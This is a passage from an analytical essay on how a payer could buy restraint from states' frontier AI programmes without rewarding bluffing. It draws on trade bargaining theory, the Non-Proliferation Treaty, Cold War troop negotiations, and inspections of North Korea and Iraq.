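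Bagwell and Staiger (2018), in *Multilateral Trade Bargaining and Dominant Strategies*, model how these two rules affect bargaining between governments. In the model, three countries trade two goods. Each country proposes tariffs, and the negotiators then rebalance the proposals so that no country gives more than it receives. Together the rules hold the world price steady, so a country's proposal affects how much it trades but not the price. Each country therefore has a dominant strategy, a proposal that is best for it whatever the others propose. It gains nothing by misstating what it wants or by guessing what the others will do.

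A simpler case with made-up numbers shows why. One country wants to buy 10 units at a fixed price, and two others each want to sell 8. The negotiators cut each seller back to 5. A seller that claimed to want to sell 12 would still get 5, and one that asked for only 3 would sell less than it wants, so neither gains by lying. But this depends on how the negotiators share out the cuts. If they divided the 10 units in proportion to what each seller asked for, a seller that claimed 12 would get 6 instead of 5. A payer that divided a limited supply of chips in proportion to members' requests would give them the same reason to exaggerate.

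The rules work because nobody can bargain over the price, so the price has to be right from the start. Bagwell and Staiger find that the outcome is efficient only if the initial tariffs produce the world price that would result if no government used tariffs to shift prices in its own favour. A payer that fixed a price for restraint would face the same difficulty. No state could raise the price by sounding more attached to its programme, but serious states would keep building if the price were too low, and the payer would waste money if it were too high.

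Offering every state the same terms stops a state from overstating what a real programme is worth to it, but not from selling a programme that does not exist. The payer cannot see whether a state has held anything back, the way a buyer of traded goods can see whether a shipment arrives.

The order of negotiations matters too. Bagwell and Staiger had earlier found that equal treatment and reciprocity together protect governments from "bilateral opportunism", in which two governments make a deal at a third's expense. But their *Backward Stealing and Forward Manipulation in the WTO* (2004) shows that equal treatment alone is not enough when governments negotiate one after another. Early bargainers can shape their deals to influence later deals, and later bargainers can take some of the benefit that earlier ones had secured. Something similar could happen with the nine members in the example.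 Each would collect another 9 if the tenth state got its price, so they would have a reason to help it sound serious.

### Does refusing one claimant deter the next?

Instead of signing a clause, a payer could refuse doubtful claims and hope that other states noticed. Governments facing several separatist groups have a similar choice, because conceding to one group may encourage the rest.

In *Building Reputation*, Walter (2006) examined all the separatist movements she could identify between 1956 and 2002. Governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a group if the country had many ethnic groups and if land that might later be disputed was valuable. Governments that refused one group were also significantly less likely to face another challenge. In a companion article, *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede*, Walter argues that groups decide whether to make demands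 partly by looking at what their government has already conceded. Her later book, *Reputation and Civil War*, adds laboratory experiments with undergraduates and interprets Indonesia's wars in East Timor and Aceh as warnings to the country's other minorities.

Newer data do not support Walter's theory. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, argue that earlier lists included too many violent movements in poorer countries and missed many peaceful ones. They counted 464 movements in 120 countries from 1945 to 2012, more than twice as many as the earlier lists, and coded how governments had responded in a random sample of 106. When they repeated Walter's test, they found no sign that governments refused one group to deter others. Only 150 of the 464 movements turned violent, so leaving out peaceful ones could easily have distorted the earlier results.

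The better data therefore weaken the case for relying on reputation, although the theory may still hold in narrower conditions, for instance if groups are encouraged mainly by concessions that a government makes after fighting. Separatists also differ from bluffers because most of them presumably want what they ask for. An equal-treatment clause doesn't depend on other states drawing the right lesson from a refusal, because it makes giving way immediately expensive for the payer.

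### What did the Non-Proliferation Treaty give everyone?

The NPT is the closest precedent for a general benefit in return for restraint. Its preamble affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties. Under Article V, members could also share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without paying for the research behind them. States outside the treaty risked losing access to nuclear fuel, on which the United States and the Soviet Union had a near-monopoly until 1977.

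The terms were equal only among the states that gave up nuclear weapons, since five others could keep theirs. The Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles objected to this during the negotiations. Latin America's treaty banning nuclear weapons did not discriminate in this way, and *The Nuclear Club* quotes him calling it "far superior to the draft before us".

Many states also received, or already had, something that the treaty did not provide. Verdier models the nuclear powers as buying restraint from states that have local rivals. In his model, a state will accept a payment a if

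a ≥ z − c − d

In Verdier's model, a state gives up nuclear weapons only if it is offered at least z − c − d. Here z measures the state's rivalry with a neighbour and so what it loses by giving up the weapons, c is what they would cost to build, and d is the penalty for staying outside the regime. With made-up values of 12, 4 and 3, the state must be offered at least 5. Verdier concludes that the nuclear powers do best by treating states differently according to how much each loses by complying, and he reports that membership data fit this pattern.

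| Cost of giving up weapons | What the nuclear powers should do | Verdier's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Offer the treaty alone | Mexico, Senegal, Morocco, Sweden |
| Intermediate | Add a separate promise or threat | Norway, South Korea, Egypt, Ukraine |
| High | Leave the state out, and perhaps punish it | Israel, India, Pakistan |

The additions were often large. NATO members had American protection, Eastern European states had Soviet protection, and Ukraine received financial help. Verdier says the United States promised to keep its troops in South Korea and also threatened to stop supplying a reactor.

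Sweden is the best example of a capable state that signed without a special deal. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could develop nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily". He said it had no wish to, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. He hoped that an agreement among the great powers would spare his government the choice. Much of the treaty's value to Sweden was therefore probably the restraint of other countries. As in the earlier example, this benefit is shared, because one member can enjoy it without leaving less for the others. A state that was building AI mainly because it feared a neighbour would get a similar benefit from a restraint agreement.

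Verdier's theory cannot show whether bluffing made the nuclear powers concede more in the separate deals, because he assumes that everyone knows how much each state would give up by signing. If the nuclear powers had not known this, a state willing to sign for the treaty's benefits alone could have pretended to need more. Japan seems to have done this when bargaining over Okinawa.

More than 30 states have explored getting nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today, according to *Durable Institution Under Fire*. The general benefits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) explain only part of this, because the superpowers also worked together to press other states to join. Separate deals can weaken a general treaty as well as support it. Chatham House's *As nuclear negotiations show, US bilateral deal-making is no substitute for multilateralism* (2025) warned that the United States could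 put the NPT at risk by prioritising its own talks with Iran. A member that has kept the rules for decades may well object if another gets special terms by straining them.

### Benefits for members and penalties for outsiders

The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues comes close to offering equal terms for chips. Parties could trade them without proving they had given up a frontier programme, so a state would gain no extra chips by exaggerating its ambitions. The members of an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would fund the regular budget, so a small country could join without paying towards it.

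Other parts of the draft leave more room for bargaining. The Council would have to unanimously approve any sale of chipmaking equipment, based on the risk that the buyer would divert it or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues are stricter about this equipment than about chips because a factory could keep making chips long after its owner had left the agreement. They also expect states with "specific leverage over AI development" to negotiate for seats on the Council. A government that exaggerated its leverage might therefore gain a seat and a veto.

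Membership is worth only the difference between what members and outsiders get. Under the draft, outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet. A state that wanted AI for its hospitals might find rented access good enough and never sign. Scher and colleagues mention that members could also cut off outsiders' access to these chips and to finished models.

In a separate essay on states that stay outside the coalition, MIRI proposes further benefits for members, including use of the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members. It also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-members. But it makes an exception to equal terms for countries with very large numbers of chips, whose membership it regards as vital. The leading members would offer these countries economic inducements and AI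 technology, then turn to sanctions if those failed. A state could try to qualify by overstating how many chips it has, though this is one of the easier claims to check.

Penalties can make equal terms much cheaper, because they reduce what a state gains by staying out. If the serious state in the example would lose 9 from exclusion, its reservation price falls from 10 to 1. Paying each of the ten states 1 then costs 10 and leaves the payer with a gain of 6, before the cost of enforcing the penalty. If the serious state would lose 10, the payer need not pay anyone. Verdier treats even the threat of a penalty as costly, since a government may first have to establish a reputation for carrying out its threats.

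A proposed coalition of middle powers would rely almost entirely on penalties. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, even if neither superpower had joined. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance which kinds of AI research were unacceptable and how to respond to each, with measures ranging from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defence. Members would share the burden of any retaliation.

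Such a scheme would reverse the usual incentive to exaggerate. A government that boasted of a forbidden training run would attract sanctions instead of a better offer, so it would be better off keeping quiet. But the entry threshold would give some states another reason to bluff. If the members had 18% of world output, a country with 3% could demand special terms for taking them past the 20% threshold. It could exaggerate its reluctance to join, though it could not easily inflate the size of its economy.

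Penalties are also least effective against superpowers, the states that matter most. The middle-power plan accepts that even full economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes it can achieve total victory.

### A common floor with extra payment for chips

A payer could combine the two approaches by giving every member the same basic benefit and paying extra only for assets that inspectors have verified. Suppose the shared tools still cost 12 but are worth only 8 to each member, because a foreign supplier could withdraw them. The serious state now needs another 2. If the payer adds 2 for everyone, it spends 32 and loses 16. If it adds 2 only for states that surrender a computing cluster, and only the serious state has one, it spends 14 and gains 2.

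Keeping the extra payment small gives bluffers less reason to buy a cluster. A bluffer gets the tools without one, so it would buy a cluster only if that cost less than 2, compared with 9 when the whole payment depended on having one. The design is still vulnerable to states that already own clusters and never meant to train frontier models. One such state would use up the payer's gain of 2, and a second would leave the payer with a loss.

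Equal treatment can apply to the rate of payment, not the total. If the payer publishes one price for each type of chip, a state that wants more money has to hand over more chips. This resembles the trade rules, under which countries choose how much to trade but cannot bargain over the price. A clause requiring equal rates would let the payer refuse special requests and still pay more to a state with more to give up.

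No published rate is likely to satisfy the United States or China, which would probably want far more than the value of their machines. The nuclear powers could leave a few reluctant states outside the NPT and still prevent most proliferation. But Scher and colleagues regard a single outsider's superintelligence as comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange, so a coalition that shared their view could not leave either country out. It would have to negotiate with each individually and accept the risk that they would exaggerate. With only two or three negotiations, it could investigate each programme closely. It could discourage other states from demanding individual terms by offering them only to states whose chips exceeded a published threshold before the talks began.

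## Can a state inflate its programme to payers and hide it from inspectors?

A state can show different people different things, even if a payer investigates its programme closely. A government wants its AI programme to look large when it asks for money, but it would rather declare a small one when the talks turn to limits. With a smaller declared programme, it will have fewer chips to surrender and fewer inspections, and rivals will have less reason to attack it.

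In 2004, North Korea seems to have felt pressure both to display its nuclear programme and to play it down. It showed Siegfried Hecker its plutonium, but *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) quotes a vice minister warning the visitors that if they told Washington the North already had nuclear weapons, "this may cause the U.S. to act against us".

A state can't easily exaggerate and hide the same chips, since inspectors will expect to see whatever it has declared. But it can exaggerate one part of its programme and hide another. It might present a warehouse of ageing chips as a frontier project while leaving its newest cluster out of its declaration, or boast about its researchers' secret methods while understating its hardware.

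### When two reasons to lie cancel out

Lewis and Sappington (1989), in *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*, studied a regulated company that could gain by lying in either direction about its costs, which the regulator doesn't know. Aguirre and Beitia (2014), in *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models*, explain that in this model a company with a higher cost per unit has lower fixed costs, so if it exaggerates one, it has to understate the other.

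Suppose a company's fixed costs are $10 lower for every extra $1 of unit cost, and the regulator covers whatever costs the company reports. A company making 12 units that overstates its unit cost by $1 collects $12 more for the units and $10 less for fixed costs, for a gain of $2. A company making 8 units would lose $2 by doing the same, and does better by understating its unit cost. At 10 units, a company gains nothing from either lie. The regulator therefore does best to order 10 units from each company in a middle range, although it would order more from some and fewer from others if it knew their true costs.

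An AI agreement could work similarly if it also protected its members from attack. A state with a more capable programme loses more by stopping, so it can ask for more money. But it also has more to fear from a preventive strike, so the protection is worth more to it and it needs less money. Suppose each extra unit of capability adds 1 to the state's loss for each month of frontier work it gives up per year, and adds 6 to the value of protection.

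If the payer asks for ten months, a state that claims an extra unit of capability can justify 4 more in payment, so states will exaggerate. If it asks for three months, the same claim lowers the payment by 3, so states will understate their programmes. At six months the claim doesn't change the payment, and the payer can offer every state the same terms without asking how capable it is. The payer would probably want more than six months from the most dangerous programmes, and would have to accept some exaggeration from those states. It would also need a reasonable estimate of how much each state feared an attack, which is hardly easier to measure than capability.

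### Setting a price for each unit

The two incentives also limit what a payer can offer for hardware. Suppose it pays r for each unit of computing that a state shuts down. A unit that the state conceals is worth v to it, after allowing for the cost of hiding it and the risk of losing it. A new unit costs c. If r is less than v, the state gains by hiding units it already has. If r is more than c, it gains by buying new ones in order to surrender them. A flat rate avoids both problems only if

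v ≤ r ≤ c

and no such rate exists if v is greater than c. With v at 4 and c at 6, the payer could offer 5. With v at 8 and c still at 6, every rate fails:

| Rate paid for each unit | Units the state already has | New units |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hides them and gains 3 on each | Has no reason to buy any to surrender |
| 7 | Hides as many as it can and gains 1 on each | Buys more to surrender and gains 1 on each |
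| 9 | Surrenders them all | Buys more to surrender and gains 3 on each |

At a rate of 7, the state both inflates its programme and hides part of it. A hidden unit is worth more to the state than the payment, so it fills its secret sites first and then sells the payer the units that don't fit.

Unfortunately v will often be greater than c. A state goes on buying chips for as long as the next one is worth more to it than it costs, so most of those it owns were worth more than their price when it bought them. Inspection can reduce the value of hiding them. Suppose a unit is worth 9 in open use, concealment costs 2, and inspectors have a 40% chance of finding and removing it. A hidden unit is then worth

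0.6 × 9 − 2 = 3.4

and a rate of 5 discourages both hiding and buying.

The state must still be willing to sign, and a payment of 50 is not enough if it owns ten units that are worth 90 in open use. The payer could add a fixed sum of 40, regardless of how many units the state declares. But a bluffer with no chips could then collect 40 without surrendering anything, so the payer would again have to work out which states were serious.

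Scarcity widens the range of workable rates. If export controls raised the cost of a new unit to 12, the payer could offer 10, which is more than a unit is worth in open use but too little to justify buying one. Scarcity also raises what smugglers would pay for a hidden unit. If they paid 12, hiding the unit would be worth 5.2 with the same inspections, still less than the payer's 10. Without inspectors, hiding it would be worth 10, and the state would have no reason to declare it.

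A dated baseline separates the two incentives more cleanly, as long as states believe the payer will keep to the date. The payer can then offer well above c without encouraging anyone to buy more chips. Inspectors can also use the sales records that establish the baseline to work out how many chips they should find, which makes hiding them harder.

### When a smaller number was better

In talks that began in Vienna in 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, argued for years about how many soldiers the Pact had in central Europe. NATO wanted each side to cut its ground troops there to a ceiling of 700,000. In 1976 the Pact declared about 805,000, close to NATO's own total of roughly 790,000. Western governments thought the Pact had about 150,000 more than it admitted.

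Under a common ceiling, the more soldiers a side declared, the more it would have to withdraw. The Pact would have had to withdraw about 105,000 soldiers by its own figures and about 255,000 by NATO's estimate. It therefore had a reason to understate its strength, though this does not prove that it did. The two sides may have counted differently, for instance in whether they included soldiers who did jobs that civilians did in the West. NATO also had a reason to prefer a high estimate, since it would have required deeper Soviet cuts.

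For years the West insisted that the two sides agree on troop figures before any reductions. It dropped this demand in December 1985 and asked for more inspection instead, but the talks ended in 1989 without a treaty. A payer that set a ceiling on AI chips would give a state the same incentive the Warsaw Pact had to understate its holdings. If the payer paid for each chip withdrawn, the incentive would reverse, and the state would want the highest starting figure it could defend.

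North Korea's declaration of June 2008 was also on the low side. It reportedly listed between 30 and 38 kilograms of plutonium, when some American estimates ran as high as 50. The United States eased some trade sanctions in return and later took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Neither reward depended on the amount of plutonium declared, so North Korea would have gained nothing by declaring more, and it could keep any plutonium it left out.

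The plutonium figure may have been accurate, since outsiders did not know exactly how the reactor had run. The bigger omission was uranium. North Korea had handed over more than 18,000 pages of operating records, and American analysts reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on the paper. The talks broke down in December 2008, after the North refused to promise in writing that inspectors could take samples. Two years later Hecker saw the hall of centrifuges. North Korea had once asked for a billion dollars a year to stop its missile exports, but by the time of these talks it was careful not to declare too much.

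### What inspectors learn by accident

A state may refuse inspectors even if its declaration is true. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also learn how to defeat the state they are inspecting. In their model, one state could arm in secret, and the other could respond by going to war or arming too. A deal needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather break the deal and use what it has learned.

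Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a state gains 12 by cheating if inspectors miss it and loses 20 if they catch it. They need at least a 37.5% chance of catching it, because

0.625 × 12 = 0.375 × 20

Suppose the inspecting side would lose 5 by breaking the deal if it had learned nothing, but every ten percentage points of detection give it information worth 2 in a conflict. Above 25% detection it would do better to attack, so the inspected state can't safely allow more than that. The deal needs at least 37.5%, so the two sides can't agree. If a better inspection method gave away information worth only 1 per ten points, the safe limit would rise to 50%, and any level between 37.5% and 50% would work.

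Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible when inspection reveals nothing of military value, however tempting it is to cheat. The two sides can add inspectors until cheating is no longer worthwhile. On this view, a payer worried about concealment should work on making inspection less revealing as well as more thorough.

#### Iraq

Iraq is a recent case. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its weapons of mass destruction before the United Nations would lift sanctions, so sanctions relief was in effect a payment for restraint. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

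The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country afterwards. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of its report, concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons later. According to RFE/RL, inspectors under the group's head, Charles Duelfer, found that Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous about what he had, mainly to deter Iran. Many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether Iraq had such weapons.

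Coe and Vaynman reject this account and argue that Saddam was protecting himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. They also wanted to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also ran his bodyguard. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved places of this kind, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials worrying about the regime's security.

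This explains the pattern of obstruction well, but Saddam may also have wanted to look armed. Baliga and Sjöström cite a study of captured Iraqi records in which he refused to remove all doubt about his weapons because he thought that doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a state with two enemies, one that attacks if the state looks weak and another that attacks if it seems to be growing strong. Such a state may do best to leave both unsure of its strength.

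Iraq's earlier lies made its position worse. It had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, and outsiders learned of it only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) points out in *Cheater's Dilemma* that further admissions made the UN less likely to lift sanctions, while continued denial also kept them in place. A state that had exaggerated its AI programme to be paid more could face a similar problem. If it later admitted that some of the chips it had claimed never existed, inspectors might reasonably suspect that it was hiding them.

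#### Britain's empty cupboard

States also refuse inspections to hide that they are weaker than they appear. Between the world wars, France wanted any limits on armies and air forces to include inspections, but Britain resisted. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", and the First Lord spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France, and France would have trusted that promise less if it had known how low the stocks were.

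Warships were easier to limit than aircraft because they took years to build and spies could count them. The great powers could therefore limit large ships without inspections. Satellites can similarly find the biggest data centres. But what a state does inside them is harder to verify, as it was with aircraft factories, which governments at the time knew could switch quickly from civilian to military production.

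#### The missile treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to inspect missiles without revealing too many secrets. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and the United States later concluded that such inspections would expose its own secrets too. The treaty they signed in 1987 allowed narrower inspections. Inspectors monitored a production plant with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. They could still have missed some violations, but both governments considered that risk acceptable.

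### Pretending to be weak

A strong state may hide its strength even when showing it could get better terms. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) begins with China's entry into the Korean War. In late 1950, China wanted to stop American troops from advancing through North Korea, and a visible army might have deterred them. Instead, China secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers across the border. American commanders thought they faced about 70,000, went ahead with their offensive in November, and suffered a heavy defeat.

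In Slantchev's model, a state that makes a large demand reveals that it is strong, so an opponent who refuses will also prepare for a harder fight. Suppose a strong state can demand 60 or 50 out of 100. The opponent refuses the larger demand 40% of the time and then prepares, which leaves the state with 30 from the war. The opponent refuses the smaller demand only 10% of the time and does not prepare, so the war is worth 40. The larger demand brings an average of

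0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48

and the smaller one brings 49. The strong state does slightly better by passing for a weak one.

A government that expected talks over AI to fail might reason in the same way. If it advertised its best work and the payer then refused, it could face sabotage or tighter controls on chips, so it might prefer to ask for a modest sum and keep its most advanced cluster secret. A payer that took the modest request as proof of a modest programme would badly underestimate it. Slantchev suspects that democracies are less able to do this, because public debate reveals how determined they are. Countries whose leading AI companies compete for customers by announcing what their models can do are probably less able to do it too.

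### Would an AI inspection give much away?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are optimistic about inspecting projects to build superintelligence. They rely on a theory from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), which holds that a technology with both civilian and military uses is easier to control if outsiders can tell the two uses apart, because inspectors then don't need to look as closely. It also helps if the technology is not spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, because inspectors then come across fewer unrelated secrets.

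Katzke and Futerman think AI in general fails on both counts. But they expect a superintelligence project to stand out, since it would need the largest data centres and its product would not be in use anywhere until the project succeeded. Satellites can already detect buildings of that size, so declaring them would reveal little. A government could protect its military AI systems by running them elsewhere. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms made training runs much smaller.

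Nuclear experience partly supports them. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share even the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He thinks inspectors could check AI chips without exposing their users' data, but only if engineers first develop secure methods, comparable to the sensor used for missiles.

The argument works better for a ban than for a payment. To enforce a ban, inspectors need to know whether a prohibited training run is taking place. A payer also wants to know what the state would have built without the money. The best evidence of that is the state's plans and training methods, which a serious state most wants to keep secret. A company renting space in the same data centre may also object, since inspectors could learn about its models.

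Katzke and Futerman also assume that neither state wants to race if the other holds back, so inspection can be far from perfect. Their example gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Suppose that a state racing alone gets 2 and the one left behind gets 0. A state should then hold back if it is more than one-ninth sure that the other will, since at that point

10 × 1/9 = 2 × 1/9 + 1 × 8/9

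A state in this position needs reassurance but not payment. Now suppose that racing alone is worth 12 to it. It does better by racing whatever the other state does, so the payer has to give it at least 2 to hold back, and it will still be tempted to take the money and race in secret. The states that really need paying are therefore the ones inspectors have to watch most closely. I think this makes the argument much less reassuring, although a frontier project is still easier to find than most uses of AI.

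### Should inspection come before payment?

In the running example, a serious state will stop for 10, its restraint is worth 16 to the payer, and half of all claimants are bluffers. If inspection cost nothing and always identified bluffers, the payer could inspect first and gain 3 on average. But if the inspection exposes secrets worth s to the serious state, that state needs 10 + s, and the payer's average gain falls to

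½ × (16 − 10 − s) = 3 − s/2

The payer gains only 1 when s is 4, and it has no deal to offer a serious state when s is above 6. The bluffer has no frontier secrets to lose and worries only that inspectors will discover it has none.

A refusal is therefore weak evidence of bluffing. Suppose half of the states are serious, and that all bluffers and 40% of serious states refuse a full inspection. A state that refuses then still has a two-in-seven chance of being serious. The payer is right not to pay it 10, but 40% of the serious programmes continue. Consent is more informative. According to PBS (2004), Duelfer called Iraq's admission of UN inspectors a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles, though the United States invaded anyway.

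The payer could inspect in stages. It might first ask to see only the chips and the power supply, which would reveal little that satellites had not already shown. If this cost a serious state 1, the payer would gain 2.5 as long as every bluffer lacked the hardware. To catch bluffers with real data centres, the payer would also need to audit budgets and plans. It could delay those audits until it had made a first payment, so that a serious state did not give up its secrets and then get nothing.

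Inspections can also lead a bluffing state to build real weapons. Baliga and Sjöström model a small power that may have advanced weapons and a big power that may attack it. Some big powers would attack only if they knew the small one was unarmed. Suppose the small power would lose 10 in an attack, which is 50% likely if inspectors show that it has no weapons and 20% likely if nobody knows. Weapons cost 4 and would deter the attack once inspectors had confirmed them. With inspections, the small power arms, because spending 4 saves it an expected loss of 5. Without inspections, it expects to lose only 2 by staying unarmed, so it does that and relies on the big power's uncertainty.

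In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a demand for inspections always raises the risk that the small power will arm. The big power may still want inspections, because without them it has to guess whether the small power is armed and sometimes attacks by mistake. Ambiguity keeps weapons from spreading only under some conditions, and the usual case for inspections holds when arming is expensive enough.

A state that bluffs about AI partly to deter a neighbour might start a real programme after inspectors expose it. A state that bluffs only for money has no such reason to build, unless it hopes to qualify for the next round of payments. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that reports only whether a state has complied, provided both sides trust it to be impartial and discreet. This would protect the secrets of a state with a real programme, but it would do less for an exposed bluffer, because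 the neighbour could guess from the missing payments that the programme was a bluff.
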